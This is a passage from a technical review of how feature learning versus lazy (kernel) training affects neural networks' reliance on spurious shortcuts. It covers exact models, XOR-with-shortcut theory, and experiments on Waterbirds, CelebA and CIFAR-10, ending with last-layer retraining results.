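George and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly with either moving or fixed features. It fits a linear function of the input by minimising squared error. The training inputs vary along a set of perpendicular directions, and the model's coefficient along each direction is θ = w²/2, where w is the weight that gradient descent adjusts. Here θ is a single coefficient, not the list of all weights. Squaring the weight makes the model a special case of a two-layer linear network, so its features move.

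Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate μw(θ* − θ), where μ is the amount of variation in the inputs along that direction and θ* is the coefficient that fits the labels best. Since θ changes at w times the rate of w, and w² = 2θ,

dθ/dt = 2μθ(θ* − θ).

Linearizing the model at its starting weights freezes the first θ at its initial value θ₀:

dθ/dt = 2μθ₀(θ* − θ).

In the linearized model the remaining error shrinks exponentially at the rate 2μθ₀, which doesn't depend on the labels. In the full model, progress feeds on itself: θ grows exponentially at a rate of about 2μθ*, then levels off as it nears θ*. The exact solution is

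θ(t) = θ* / (1 + (θ*/θ₀ − 1) e^(−2μθ*t)).

Suppose a shortcut has a target θ* of 1 and a core feature has a target of 0.5. Both directions have μ = 1 and start from the same small value. The table gives the core feature's progress toward its target when the shortcut has reached 99% of its own.

| Starting value | Core progress, full model | Core progress, linearized model | Time taken, full model | Time taken, linearized model |
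|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39% | 99% | 5.8 | about 2,300 |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 99% | 9.2 | about 2.3 million |

The linearized model treats the two directions alike because the inputs vary equally along both. In the full model, the kernel's strength along a direction is 2θ, so it grows as the model learns that direction. In the first row, it grew 990-fold along the shortcut but only 193-fold along the core feature. A smaller initialization widens this gap, and George and colleagues show that as the initialization approaches zero, the model learns its directions strictly one at a time.

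Moving features can also favour the core feature over the shortcut. If the shortcut has μ = 4 and θ* = 0.25, and the core feature has μ = 1 and θ* = 4, the linearized model learns the shortcut four times as fast because the inputs vary more along it. The full model learns the core feature first, because each feature's growth rate is 2μθ*, which is 8 for the core feature and 2 for the shortcut. George and colleagues construct a family of such reversals. The product μθ* measures how strongly a direction of the input correlates with the labels, and feature learning helps a shortcut when its correlation is stronger than the core feature's.

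It may also have little left to gain. In the earlier example, where the shortcut was four times as large as the core feature, the fixed kernel already learned the leading pattern 93 times as fast as the other. If both patterns start at 0.001, then by the time the leading one reaches 99%, the other has reached 5% in the linearized model and 0.2% in the full one. Both models get every minority example wrong at that point.

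The full and linearized models end at the same coefficients, so the shortcut's extra lead matters only if training stops early. The core feature is learned later than the shortcut, but the shortcut doesn't slow it down, because neither coefficient appears in the other's equation.

George and colleagues also use the model to study mislabelled examples, and the mathematics is nearly the same as for a minority group. The full model first fits the pattern that most examples share and fits the exceptions later. This delay helps when the exceptions are labelling mistakes, but it does harm when they are a minority group, such as landbirds photographed over water.

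### A shortcut beside XOR

One feature can suppress another only if the two interact, as they do under logistic loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar track this interaction as a nonlinear network trains. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. The third bit, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction q of the examples, called the minority group. All other bits are noise.

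The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on a fresh batch of examples at every step. Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR exactly, so a failure to learn it isn't due to a lack of capacity.

The shortcut has an advantage from the first step. By itself x₃ correlates with the label, while x₁ and x₂ each have no correlation with it. A hidden unit therefore feels a push toward x₃ whatever its present weights, but it feels a push toward XOR only so far as it already leans that way. Let ε be the size of a unit's starting weight vector and η the learning rate. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the changes per step are

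- shortcut weight: η × (current weight + ε)
- XOR weight: at most η × (current weight + ε/√d).

Both weights grow exponentially, but the shortcut's starting push is larger by a factor of about √d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what follows into phases. In the first, which is very short, training flips the sign of the shortcut weight in units where it conflicts with the output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, and soon the network predicts x₃ on almost every input. The shortcut does not yet suppress XOR, which is growing from a much smaller base.

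Suppression begins in the last phase, which takes up most of training. By then the margin (the output times the correct label) is close to m for majority examples and −m for minority examples, where m is an average of the squared shortcut weights. This is gradient starvation again, but in a network whose features move. The majority examples' weight in the gradient has fallen to 1/(1 + e^m), and the XOR weights grow more slowly, at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−m).

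The minority examples work against the shortcut. Adding up both groups, the shortcut weight grows in proportion to

1/(1 + e^m) − q.

It keeps growing only while this is positive. Over the period that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse, m rises to about log log d, which makes e^(−m) about 1/log d. Their theorem therefore requires q to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink toward zero as the number of bits increases. Under this condition, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority.

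The theorem describes the network at a time chosen to match how long it takes to learn XOR without a shortcut. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) had proved that the same kind of network learns XOR alone from d·polylog(d) examples, or d times some power of log d. Adding x₃ to the data therefore makes the network fail on a problem it could otherwise solve, at least for that long.

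The suppressed feature may recover later if the minority share q stays constant. The shortcut weight then stops growing when m reaches log((1 − q)/q), and if it overshoots, it falls, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough q, several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, and at large values of q the network came to classify both groups correctly. It also split into separate sets of units for XOR and the shortcut, and never fully lost the shortcut.

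LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve an idealized version with a single unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows at the rate

2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q).

If it starts at 0.001, the time it takes to overtake the shortcut (in steps multiplied by the learning rate) depends heavily on the minority share:

| Minority share q | Growth rate of XOR weight | Time to overtake the shortcut |
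|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 16 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 570 |

The rate goes to zero as q does. When there are no exceptions, as in the training levels of CoinRun, the network makes none of the errors that would push it toward the core feature.

### What a kernel would learn from the same examples

The theorem alone does not show that a lazy network would have been safer. That depends on what a lazy network could learn from d·polylog(d) examples, and *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that it could not learn XOR from that many.

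A kernel method trained on n examples predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ). Its prediction therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions, and the inputs determine this space before the labels play any part. There are N = d(d − 1)/2 ways to choose two bits out of d, and over uniformly random inputs the N products of two bits are uncorrelated with one another. A space of n dimensions can capture at most n/N of their squared size on average. To bring the mean squared error down to ε on every such product (ε is now an error), the method needs at least

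n ≥ (1 − ε) d(d − 1)/2

examples. With 1,000 bits and an error of 0.1, that is about 450,000. Making the network wider doesn't help, because the argument applies to any fixed kernel.

Hsu's bound concerns squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a corresponding result for classification with the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. Their data are a version of XOR rotated by 45 degrees, with d − 2 bits of noise. With high probability, every predictor built from the kernel and up to d² training examples misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs. They attribute these errors to the kernel being spread over very many random features, which can together fit the training set without concentrating on the two informative coordinates.

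On uniformly random bits, the kernel's eigenvalue for a product of k bits is of order 1/dᵏ (*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, 2026). A lazy network should therefore learn the shortcut, x₃, about d times as fast as x₁x₂.

These bounds are for XOR alone. With a shortcut in the data, the inputs carry some information about the label, so Hsu's argument doesn't apply exactly as written. But a kernel that cannot learn XOR from d·polylog(d) clean examples is very unlikely to learn it when x₃ offers an easier fit. It too would predict x₃ and fail on the minority. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that lazy training would be safer. In this problem, feature learning makes the shortcut grow exponentially, but it also makes the intended rule learnable from so few examples.

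The sample bounds don't show which kind of training would do better on the minority if a kernel also has enough data to learn XOR. That might be true in two of LaBonte and Muthukumar's settings. Their theorem also covers networks with much smaller starting weights, but the proof then needs batches whose size is a higher power of d. In their simulations, a single batch has 5,000 examples, more than the 4,950 pairs among 100 bits.

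### How much a shortcut slows the core feature

XOR with a one-bit shortcut is one case in a wider range. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) vary both the shortcut's complexity and how often it agrees with the label. In their main theoretical case, the core feature and the shortcut are both parities (products of several bits) on separate sets of bits, and each added bit makes a parity harder to learn.

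At the start of training, each extra bit in a parity shrinks the gradient toward it by a factor of about √n, where n is the input length. The shortcut's gradient is also multiplied by 1 − 2q, where q is the minority share. This factor is 0.9 when q is 5% and 0.6 when q is 20%. A shortcut that is several bits simpler can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be learned first.

Qiu and colleagues then calculate what happens once part of the network has fitted the shortcut as well as possible. The best output for a model that sees only the shortcut is log((1 − q)/q) in the direction the shortcut indicates. Under logistic loss, each majority example then contributes to the gradient with weight q and each minority example with weight 1 − q. Since the majority makes up 1 − q of the data and the minority q, both groups contribute a total of q(1 − q). Their pulls on the shortcut cancel, and their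 pulls toward the core feature add up to 2q(1 − q). Without a shortcut the corresponding total is 1/2, so the gradient toward the core feature has shrunk by a factor of

4q(1 − q).

This is 0.19 when the minority share is 5% and 0.04 when it is 1%. The core feature keeps growing, but about 5 times more slowly in the first case and 25 times more slowly in the second.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing. It uses only the outputs and the loss, so it doesn't depend on whether the features have moved. A lazy network that had fitted the shortcut equally well would show the same reduction. But feature learning can give the shortcut a longer lead before the slowdown begins, as in the quadratic model.

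In experiments with a two-layer network of 100 hidden units and a constant supply of new examples, the network learned the core feature later when the shortcut was stronger and, in general, when it was simpler. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. The shortcut's strength, meaning how often it agreed with the label, had little effect up to about 80%, but beyond that the delay rose steeply. The network still eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data instead, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance, so a delay can leave the network permanently worse at using the core feature.

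When Qiu and colleagues trained a network on staircase functions, it learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, rather than the shortcut first. Staircase functions combine x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that each term helps the network find the next. This result matters for methods that look for the minority group among a network's early mistakes. On the staircase data, the overlap between the examples these methods picked and the true minority group never reached 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

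The network also retained a strong shortcut after it had learned the core feature. The loss helps explain why. Suppose the core part of the network contributes a margin of C to every example, and the shortcut part adds S on the majority and subtracts S on the minority. At C = 0, the loss is lowest when S is log((1 − q)/q), or 2.9 for a minority share q of 5%. As C grows, the best S falls only to half of that, about 1.5. The network then classifies both groups correctly, but its output still depends on the shortcut, so it could make errors if the core feature became harder to detect.

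### Contamination by features that predict nothing

In all these cases the shortcut predicted the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also come to depend on features unrelated to the label. They proposed this partly to explain why networks trained to copy a robust model's representations still did worse than that model when conditions changed.

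The inputs are sums of many perpendicular feature directions. The core features have a positive sign in one class and a negative sign in the other, and they are enough to classify every example. The background features have random sizes between 0 and 1, independent of the class. In the test data, the background features become negative and the core features stay the same. A network that ignored the background would do equally well on the training and test data.

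The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with output weights fixed at small positive or negative values. A unit with a positive output weight raises the output whenever it is active, so training strengthens its response to the positive class and weakens its response to the negative class. After enough steps, a constant fraction of the hidden units are active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other.

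This asymmetry is what lets the background in. A ReLU unit receives a gradient only from examples on which it is active. Examples of its own class push its weight on a background feature up, and examples of the other class push it down. If the unit were active equally often on both, the pushes would cancel, because the background feature is equally large on average in the two classes. Suppose instead that the unit is active on 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, independently of the background feature, which averages 0.5. The net push is then proportional to

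½ × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.225.

It is positive for every background feature, so the weights on all of them grow together. Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with weight decay, the background features' total contribution to such a unit becomes comparable to that of the core features, up to logarithmic factors.

This does no harm in training. If the core features contribute 1 to a unit on its own class and −1 on the other, and the background adds 0.8 to both, the unit receives 1.8 on its own class and −0.2 on the other, so it is active only on its own class. When the background changes sign, the unit receives only 0.2 on its own class, and its response almost vanishes. A slightly larger shift would switch the unit off, and the network would lose the core features along with the background. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss goes to nearly zero while the loss under the shifted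 background stays large.

Their result is about the loss, which can be large even where the output has the correct sign. The failure also differs from the one in Waterbirds, where the network switches to another rule that fits the training data. Here the network's response to the right rule weakens, so the network is more like the CoinRun agent that falls into a pit than the one that runs past the coin. The result is therefore indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization, though it does show that training can make a network sensitive to something that never helped it predict the label.

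Zhang and colleagues also prove that the contamination disappears if each ReLU is replaced by the identity function. A linear unit is always active, so it receives gradients from both classes, and their contributions along the background feature cancel. This isolates the role of nonlinearity, but it can't show that feature learning causes the contamination. Linear networks can also learn features when training changes more than one layer, and the same cancellation would prevent contamination in them at least early in training. In this linear network, the output weights are fixed, so the gradient of the output with respect to each hidden weight vector is a constant times the input. The tangent kernel therefore stays fixed, and removing the nonlinearity also removes feature learning.

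Separating the two would require a ReLU network that trains lazily, with each unit active on the same examples throughout. Contamination might still occur in such a network, because the core features have opposite signs in the two classes, so a randomly initialized unit usually responds more to one class than to the other even before training.

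## Experiments that vary how much features move

In theory, features that move during training can favour either the shortcut or the core feature, so experiments are needed to show whether they amplify shortcuts in practice. In the most direct test, George and colleagues trained copies of a network from the same starting weights at different settings of the laziness dial α, then measured how well each copy did on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

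### Comparing runs at equal progress

A network usually trains faster when its features move. On a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, George and colleagues trained a four-layer network from 100 random starting points, once at α = 1 and once at α = 100 from each. After the first few steps, the runs at α = 1, where features move more, had lower training loss. George and colleagues therefore compare runs at equal training loss, not after equal numbers of steps.

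At equal loss, the ordinary networks did better on test points inside large areas of a single class, while the lazy networks did better on points in small disks of one class and in the narrow areas beside them.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where George and colleagues ranked the photographs by consistency score, which estimates how likely a model trained without a given photograph is to classify it correctly. Both networks learned the high-scoring photographs first, but the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring photographs was wider in the ordinary network (α = 1). The lazy network trained for 1,000 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 200, so comparing them by training time would have been misleading.

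If two runs are matched on average loss, the run with lower loss on one group of training examples must have higher loss on another, and the gap is large if that other group is small. For example, if the minority makes up 5% of the data and the average loss is 0.2, a run with a majority loss of 0.15 has a minority loss of 1.15, while a run with a majority loss of 0.10 has a minority loss of 2.1. The comparison shows how each run's progress is split between easy and hard examples, but not which run will end up with the better rule.

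### Faces and birds

George and colleagues ran their shortcut tests on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 photographs, at α = 0.5, 1 and 100, to predict whether the person shown was blond. Gender is the shortcut, since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. It is a weaker shortcut than the background in Waterbirds, because "not blond" is the better guess for both women and men. They measured accuracy on a balanced set with 180 photographs of each combination of gender and hair colour.

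The Waterbirds experiment used the full training set and the same three settings of α. The paper describes the balanced set as 180 training images from each of the four groups. The standard training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so some of the 180 in that group must be repeats or come from elsewhere.

Here the experimenters matched the runs by majority accuracy instead of average loss, so that a run that had learned less would not look more robust. They plotted accuracy on the minority examples against accuracy on the majority examples during training. Early in training on both datasets, the lazy run classified more of the minority examples correctly at the same majority accuracy. This was true of both training and test images, and the lazy run also had higher accuracy on the balanced test data during this phase.

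Later in training, the three runs converged. On Waterbirds, the runs with moving features even finished slightly ahead.

These results support amplification, but only for part of training, as in the quadratic model. A network may rely more on the shortcut than a lazy one would if training stops as soon as average accuracy looks good, but there may be no difference if training continues to convergence.

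The size of the final difference is unclear because George and colleagues report learning curves, not final scores for each group. They also say that the lazy run differed from the other two, but not whether α = 0.5 was worse than α = 1. A steady increase in shortcut reliance as α fell would have been stronger evidence that feature movement itself was the cause.

Of the two datasets, CelebA better shows the effect of having no learned features, because its network started from random weights rather than ImageNet features. Its lazy run still finished close to the others.

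### When the same preference helps

George and colleagues also assigned random wrong labels to 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At first, both the ordinary and the lazy network learned only the correct labels, and their loss on the mislabelled images rose. The lazy network started to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to about 1.5. The ordinary network started at about 1.25, so it had learned more of the real pattern before it began memorizing. Its best test loss was also lower.

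The delay that harms minority groups is also useful, because it slows the network's memorization of errors in its data. Using a lazier network to avoid shortcuts would therefore have a drawback, since it would memorize those errors more quickly.

The dial also lowers the learning rate, and the smaller steps alone might have produced the difference. To check, George and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the mislabelled data at learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001, the rate used for the lazy network. At equal progress, all of them followed the same path, at least early in training. The network trained at the smallest rate did stay closer to linear, but its measures of linearity still fell to about 0.9, while those at α = 100 stayed near 1. Small steps therefore don't explain the lazy network's behaviour on mislabelled images. George and colleagues did not report the same check for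 the shortcut experiments.

### How many directions a network uses

The convergence late in training raises the question of whether fully trained lazy and rich networks differ in how much of the input they use. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, test this by mixing inputs. Let P be the projection onto a few directions of the input space and P⊥ the projection onto all the others. From two examples x₁ and x₂, they make the mixed input

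P x₁ + P⊥ x₂.

If the network treats the mixture just as it treats x₁, it is using only the few directions in P. This counts as simplicity bias for Morwani and colleagues if a new network trained on P⊥x alone can also classify the data well. Otherwise, the first network would only have ignored directions that were useless for classification.

They prove that rich networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a broad family of datasets. In these datasets, the input coordinates are independent given the label. A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes. Other coordinates may separate them equally well, but only with a nonlinear boundary, for example when one class has values near 0 and the other has values near −1 and +1. If an infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling converges on such data, under some technical conditions every hidden unit responds only to the simple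 coordinate, however many other coordinates there are.

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for lazy networks on one dataset. The simple coordinate is +γ in one class and −γ in the other. Each of the remaining d − 1 coordinates is +1 or −1 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. If d is large enough, and γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, the sign of the simple coordinate alone determines the predicted label. This holds even though the other coordinates have a combined length of √(d − 1) in the positive class, which is much greater than γ, so the network isn't simply relying on whatever is largest.

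The theorem for rich networks is more general than the one for lazy networks, and it covers the whole output rather than only the predicted label. These differences may reflect what could be proved more than how the networks differ, so Morwani and colleagues also ran experiments. They passed images through a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small head with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 outputs. The initial weights put the head in either the rich or the lazy regime. The table gives the number of directions in P, the head's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its accuracy on mixed inputs when the label of x₁ is counted as correct.

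| Dataset | Rich: directions | Rich: ordinary / mixed | Lazy: directions | Lazy: ordinary / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% / 91.5% | 6 | 90.5% / 89.7% |
| Imagenette (ten object classes) | 10 | 79.5% / 75.9% | 15 | 80.0% / 68.3% |
| Imagenette (two classes) | 1 | 93.1% / 89.9% | 1 | 92.8% / 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a photograph | 1 | 99.7% / 94.2% | 2 | 99.7% / 99.5% |

On Waterbirds, replacing the values in all but three directions with those from another image, x₂, lowered the rich head's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When the correct answer was instead the label of x₂, both heads scored about 62%. This is close to chance, because about three quarters of the images show landbirds, so two random images have the same label about 64% of the time.

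The directions that the rich head ignored contained useful information. Morwani and colleagues removed the main directions used by one head and trained a second head on what remained. The two heads shared about 85% of their mistakes on Waterbirds, compared with 97% for two heads trained independently on the full input.

The difference between three directions and six doesn't show that feature learning doubles simplicity bias, because the experimenters found the directions in different ways. For the rich head, they took the strongest directions in the first layer's weights. This didn't work for the lazy head, whose weights stayed spread over many directions throughout training, so they searched for a projection P that made the head accurate on Px and uninformative on P⊥x. A similar search on the rich head might have found fewer than three directions, or might have shown that the two heads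 were about equal. It is safer to conclude that a lazy network can depend on very few directions even when its weights are spread over many.

Using few directions doesn't necessarily mean relying on a shortcut either, because one of the three directions used on Waterbirds could represent the bird. The table gives only average accuracies, not those on the minority groups, so we can't tell from it which property of the image the heads used. Both heads also took as input features that the ResNet-50 had already learned, and the experiment varied only whether the features inside the head moved.

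### Adding feature learning to a kernel

A different way to isolate feature learning is to start with a kernel method and add it. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, do this with an algorithm they call a recursive feature machine. It compares two inputs with the kernel

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖_M / L),  where  ‖x − z‖²_M = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z).

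L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction of the input counts toward the distance. M starts as the identity, so at first all pixels count equally. The algorithm fits the training data with this kernel and then replaces M by the average of

∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

over the training inputs, where the gradient is now with respect to the input, not the weights. It then fits the data again with the new kernel, and so on. If the output is twice as sensitive to one pixel as to another, the next kernel counts squared differences in that pixel four times as heavily.

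Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that ordinary networks learn features in much the same way. In networks trained on 121 tasks, they compared each layer's weights (as the matrix WᵀW) with that layer's average gradient product and found a median correlation above 0.85. They argue that this kind of learning reinforces spurious features, because a simple feature that tracks the label has a large effect on the output, and the next update increases that effect.

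Several of their networks did rely on such features. One classified pictures of trucks and planes that had a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes, and it used only the star. Another detected lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.8% accuracy, largely by using the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

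The clearest comparison of fixed and moving features comes from the recursive feature machine. The training set had 500 planes and 53 trucks, again with a star that gave away the label. The machine fitted all the training data from the first round, when its kernel was still fixed, but scored only 55.8% on a balanced test set. As it updated M, the star pixels came to dominate and test accuracy rose to 100%. Training accuracy was the same throughout, so a worse fit to the training data does not explain why the fixed kernel relied less on the star.

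In this experiment, feature learning clearly increased reliance on the star. But the test pictures also had the star, so this reliance raised accuracy. If the stars had been swapped, the final machine would very likely have failed. The machine with a fixed kernel might have been less affected, but it was already hardly better than chance at telling planes from trucks.

The same update can also work against a shortcut. In the earlier ridge example, the inputs are (4s, c), where the shortcut s agrees with the label in 95% of cases and the core feature c always does. We use the linear kernel xᵀMz with a penalty of 0.3. We update only the diagonal of M, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with the star, and rescale it so its entries still add up to 2.

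| Updates of M | Weight on shortcut | Weight on core feature | Minority output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

After one update, the model goes from getting every minority example wrong to getting every one right. The shortcut had an advantage because it was large, so the model needed only a small weight per unit of input to use it. The update removes that advantage because it measures sensitivity per unit of input. The star's advantage is different, because it occupies a few pixels that each reveal the label completely, while the shape of a plane is spread over thousands of pixels that each reveal very little. Sensitivity per pixel is therefore highest at the star.

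*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses linear machines of this kind and shows that the path M takes depends on the data, the noise and the strength of regularization. A general claim that feature learning reinforces shortcuts would have to hold across all of these conditions, and the two-feature example already contradicts it.

### Learning rate and weight decay

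In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues report what may look like strong evidence against amplification. They trained many kinds of network on data with shortcuts, including digits whose colour predicted the label, photographs joined to digits, CelebA and Waterbirds. Larger learning rates consistently reduced the networks' reliance on the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. Most of the networks trained until they classified every training example correctly, so the result was not simply due to stopping training too soon at smaller learning rates.

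If higher learning rates also move features further, then more feature learning coincided with less shortcut reliance. Barsbey and colleagues found that classes were better separated in the last hidden layer at high learning rates, but they didn't measure how far the kernel moved, and the mechanism they propose doesn't require it to move.

That mechanism depends on the network making confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and gets the minority examples wrong. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident about these mistakes, and the minority examples then dominate the cross-entropy loss.

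With two classes and a minority share of 10%, the two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel when the output is log 9, or about 2.2. A network trained with small steps can settle there. If large steps carry the output to 5, the minority supplies 94% of the total gradient weight, and the next update pushes hard against the shortcut.

Barsbey and colleagues found that networks did better on balanced test data when the minority's share of the loss had peaked at a higher value during training. This supports the mechanism, but the calculation uses only outputs and labels, so a lazy network whose outputs overshot in the same way would also be pushed. The experiments therefore show that shortcut reliance depends on how a network is optimized, but not whether moving features contributed. Varying the learning rate at α = 100 would test this more directly.

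The results also seem to conflict with George and colleagues' finding that learning rate made no difference on mislabelled images, but George and colleagues may have used learning rates too low to produce the overshoot. They went no higher than 0.01, whereas Barsbey and colleagues illustrate their mechanism by comparing 0.001 with 0.1.

Weight decay is another setting that might affect how long a network keeps a shortcut. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied it on CIFAR-10 images whose coloured border matched the class 95% of the time. They argue that moderate weight decay moves a network from a shortcut with large weights to a better rule with smaller ones. Their results don't support this, because accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% at the weakest settings and 55–58% at the moderate ones. They also assume in one place that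 shortcuts need larger weights and in another that shortcuts need smaller ones. Given both problems, the experiment is not usable evidence for either side.

### Richness and new conditions

Several more recent studies vary richness and test networks on unfamiliar inputs without planting a shortcut in the data. In some of them, it is the lazy network that fails to learn the intended rule.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) varies the size of the initial weights in networks trained on a version of XOR with continuous inputs. The training data leave out one region of the input space. Networks that started with small weights learned features and classified the missing region correctly, while lazy networks, which started with larger weights, did not. The feature-learning networks had learned to ignore irrelevant variation in the input.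 The lazy ones had spread the inputs across nearly perpendicular random directions, which gave them little basis for treating a new input like a familiar one.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* describes a similar contrast in networks trained to judge whether two symbols are the same. Rich networks learned the relation itself and applied it to new symbols, while lazy networks relied on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs. According to the paper's bound, the number of training symbols a lazy network needs may grow with the square of the input dimension.

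If those statistical differences count as a shortcut, this is the opposite of amplification. The likely reason is that the initial features represent the intended rule only weakly, which also made XOR hard for a fixed kernel. On CelebA, by contrast, the lazy run could eventually recognize blond hair about as well as the other runs, so there was less to gain from moving the features.

Such comparisons are harder to interpret when the networks also differ in final accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at many settings of the output scale and tested them on corrupted images of the same kinds. Accuracy on the corrupted images rose steadily with richness, but so did accuracy on clean ones. A network that classifies 60% of clean images correctly is unlikely to classify 80% of corrupted ones correctly, so much of the gain may come from richer networks being better classifiers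 overall. Isolating robustness would require comparing networks with the same clean accuracy, as George and colleagues compared minority accuracy at equal majority accuracy.

Chou and colleagues also tested how well the learned features transferred to CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs with a hundred classes. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as the networks entered the rich regime, then fell sharply when the output scale was about a tenth of its best value, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed high. A plausible explanation is that very rich training discards or distorts properties of the image that the CIFAR-10 labels don't require.

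*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds, in theory, that networks with an intermediate amount of feature learning can generalize better than those at the lazy or rich extreme, depending on the task. George and colleagues' shortcut experiments tested nothing between α = 1 and α = 100, so they could have missed an intermediate value that does better on minority groups than either.

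## Experiments that freeze the features

A network trained all at once may fail on minority groups because its hidden layers represent the core feature badly, or because its last layer gives a well-represented core feature too little weight. Changing α affects both. Researchers can separate the two causes by freezing the hidden layers and refitting only the last layer.

### Refitting the last layer

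Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and applied it to Waterbirds.

1. Train an ImageNet-pretrained network on the usual unbalanced training set, with no correction for the background.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything below it. Each image now corresponds to a fixed list of numbers, the activities of the last hidden layer.
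3. Build a small balanced set from held-out images. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the other three.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that lets the weights of unhelpful units go to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

Researchers usually score such experiments by worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. Kirichenko and colleagues used two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the shortcut.

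| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy nearly doubled although the hidden layers had not changed. A linear layer can use only information that is accessible in its inputs, so the network must already have represented hair colour well, for men as well as women. Its original last layer had underused that information. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on data that resemble the training set.

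For comparison, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where it does worst, scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data, while refitting the last layer needs them only for the small held-out set.

A second test on Waterbirds led to the same conclusion without refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognize the birds, but it often misclassified them when the background conflicted.

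This network was pretrained on ImageNet, so its ability to recognize birds may have come from that rather than from Waterbirds. To test whether the result holds without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed an object that was harder to recognize and defined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing.

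When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit, the refitted layer could not identify it as well as a network trained without the shortcut could, so the failure lay at least partly in the representation. But when the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of the training images, the refitted layer did almost as well as that network.

Refitting also has limits on a larger scale. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the network's last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

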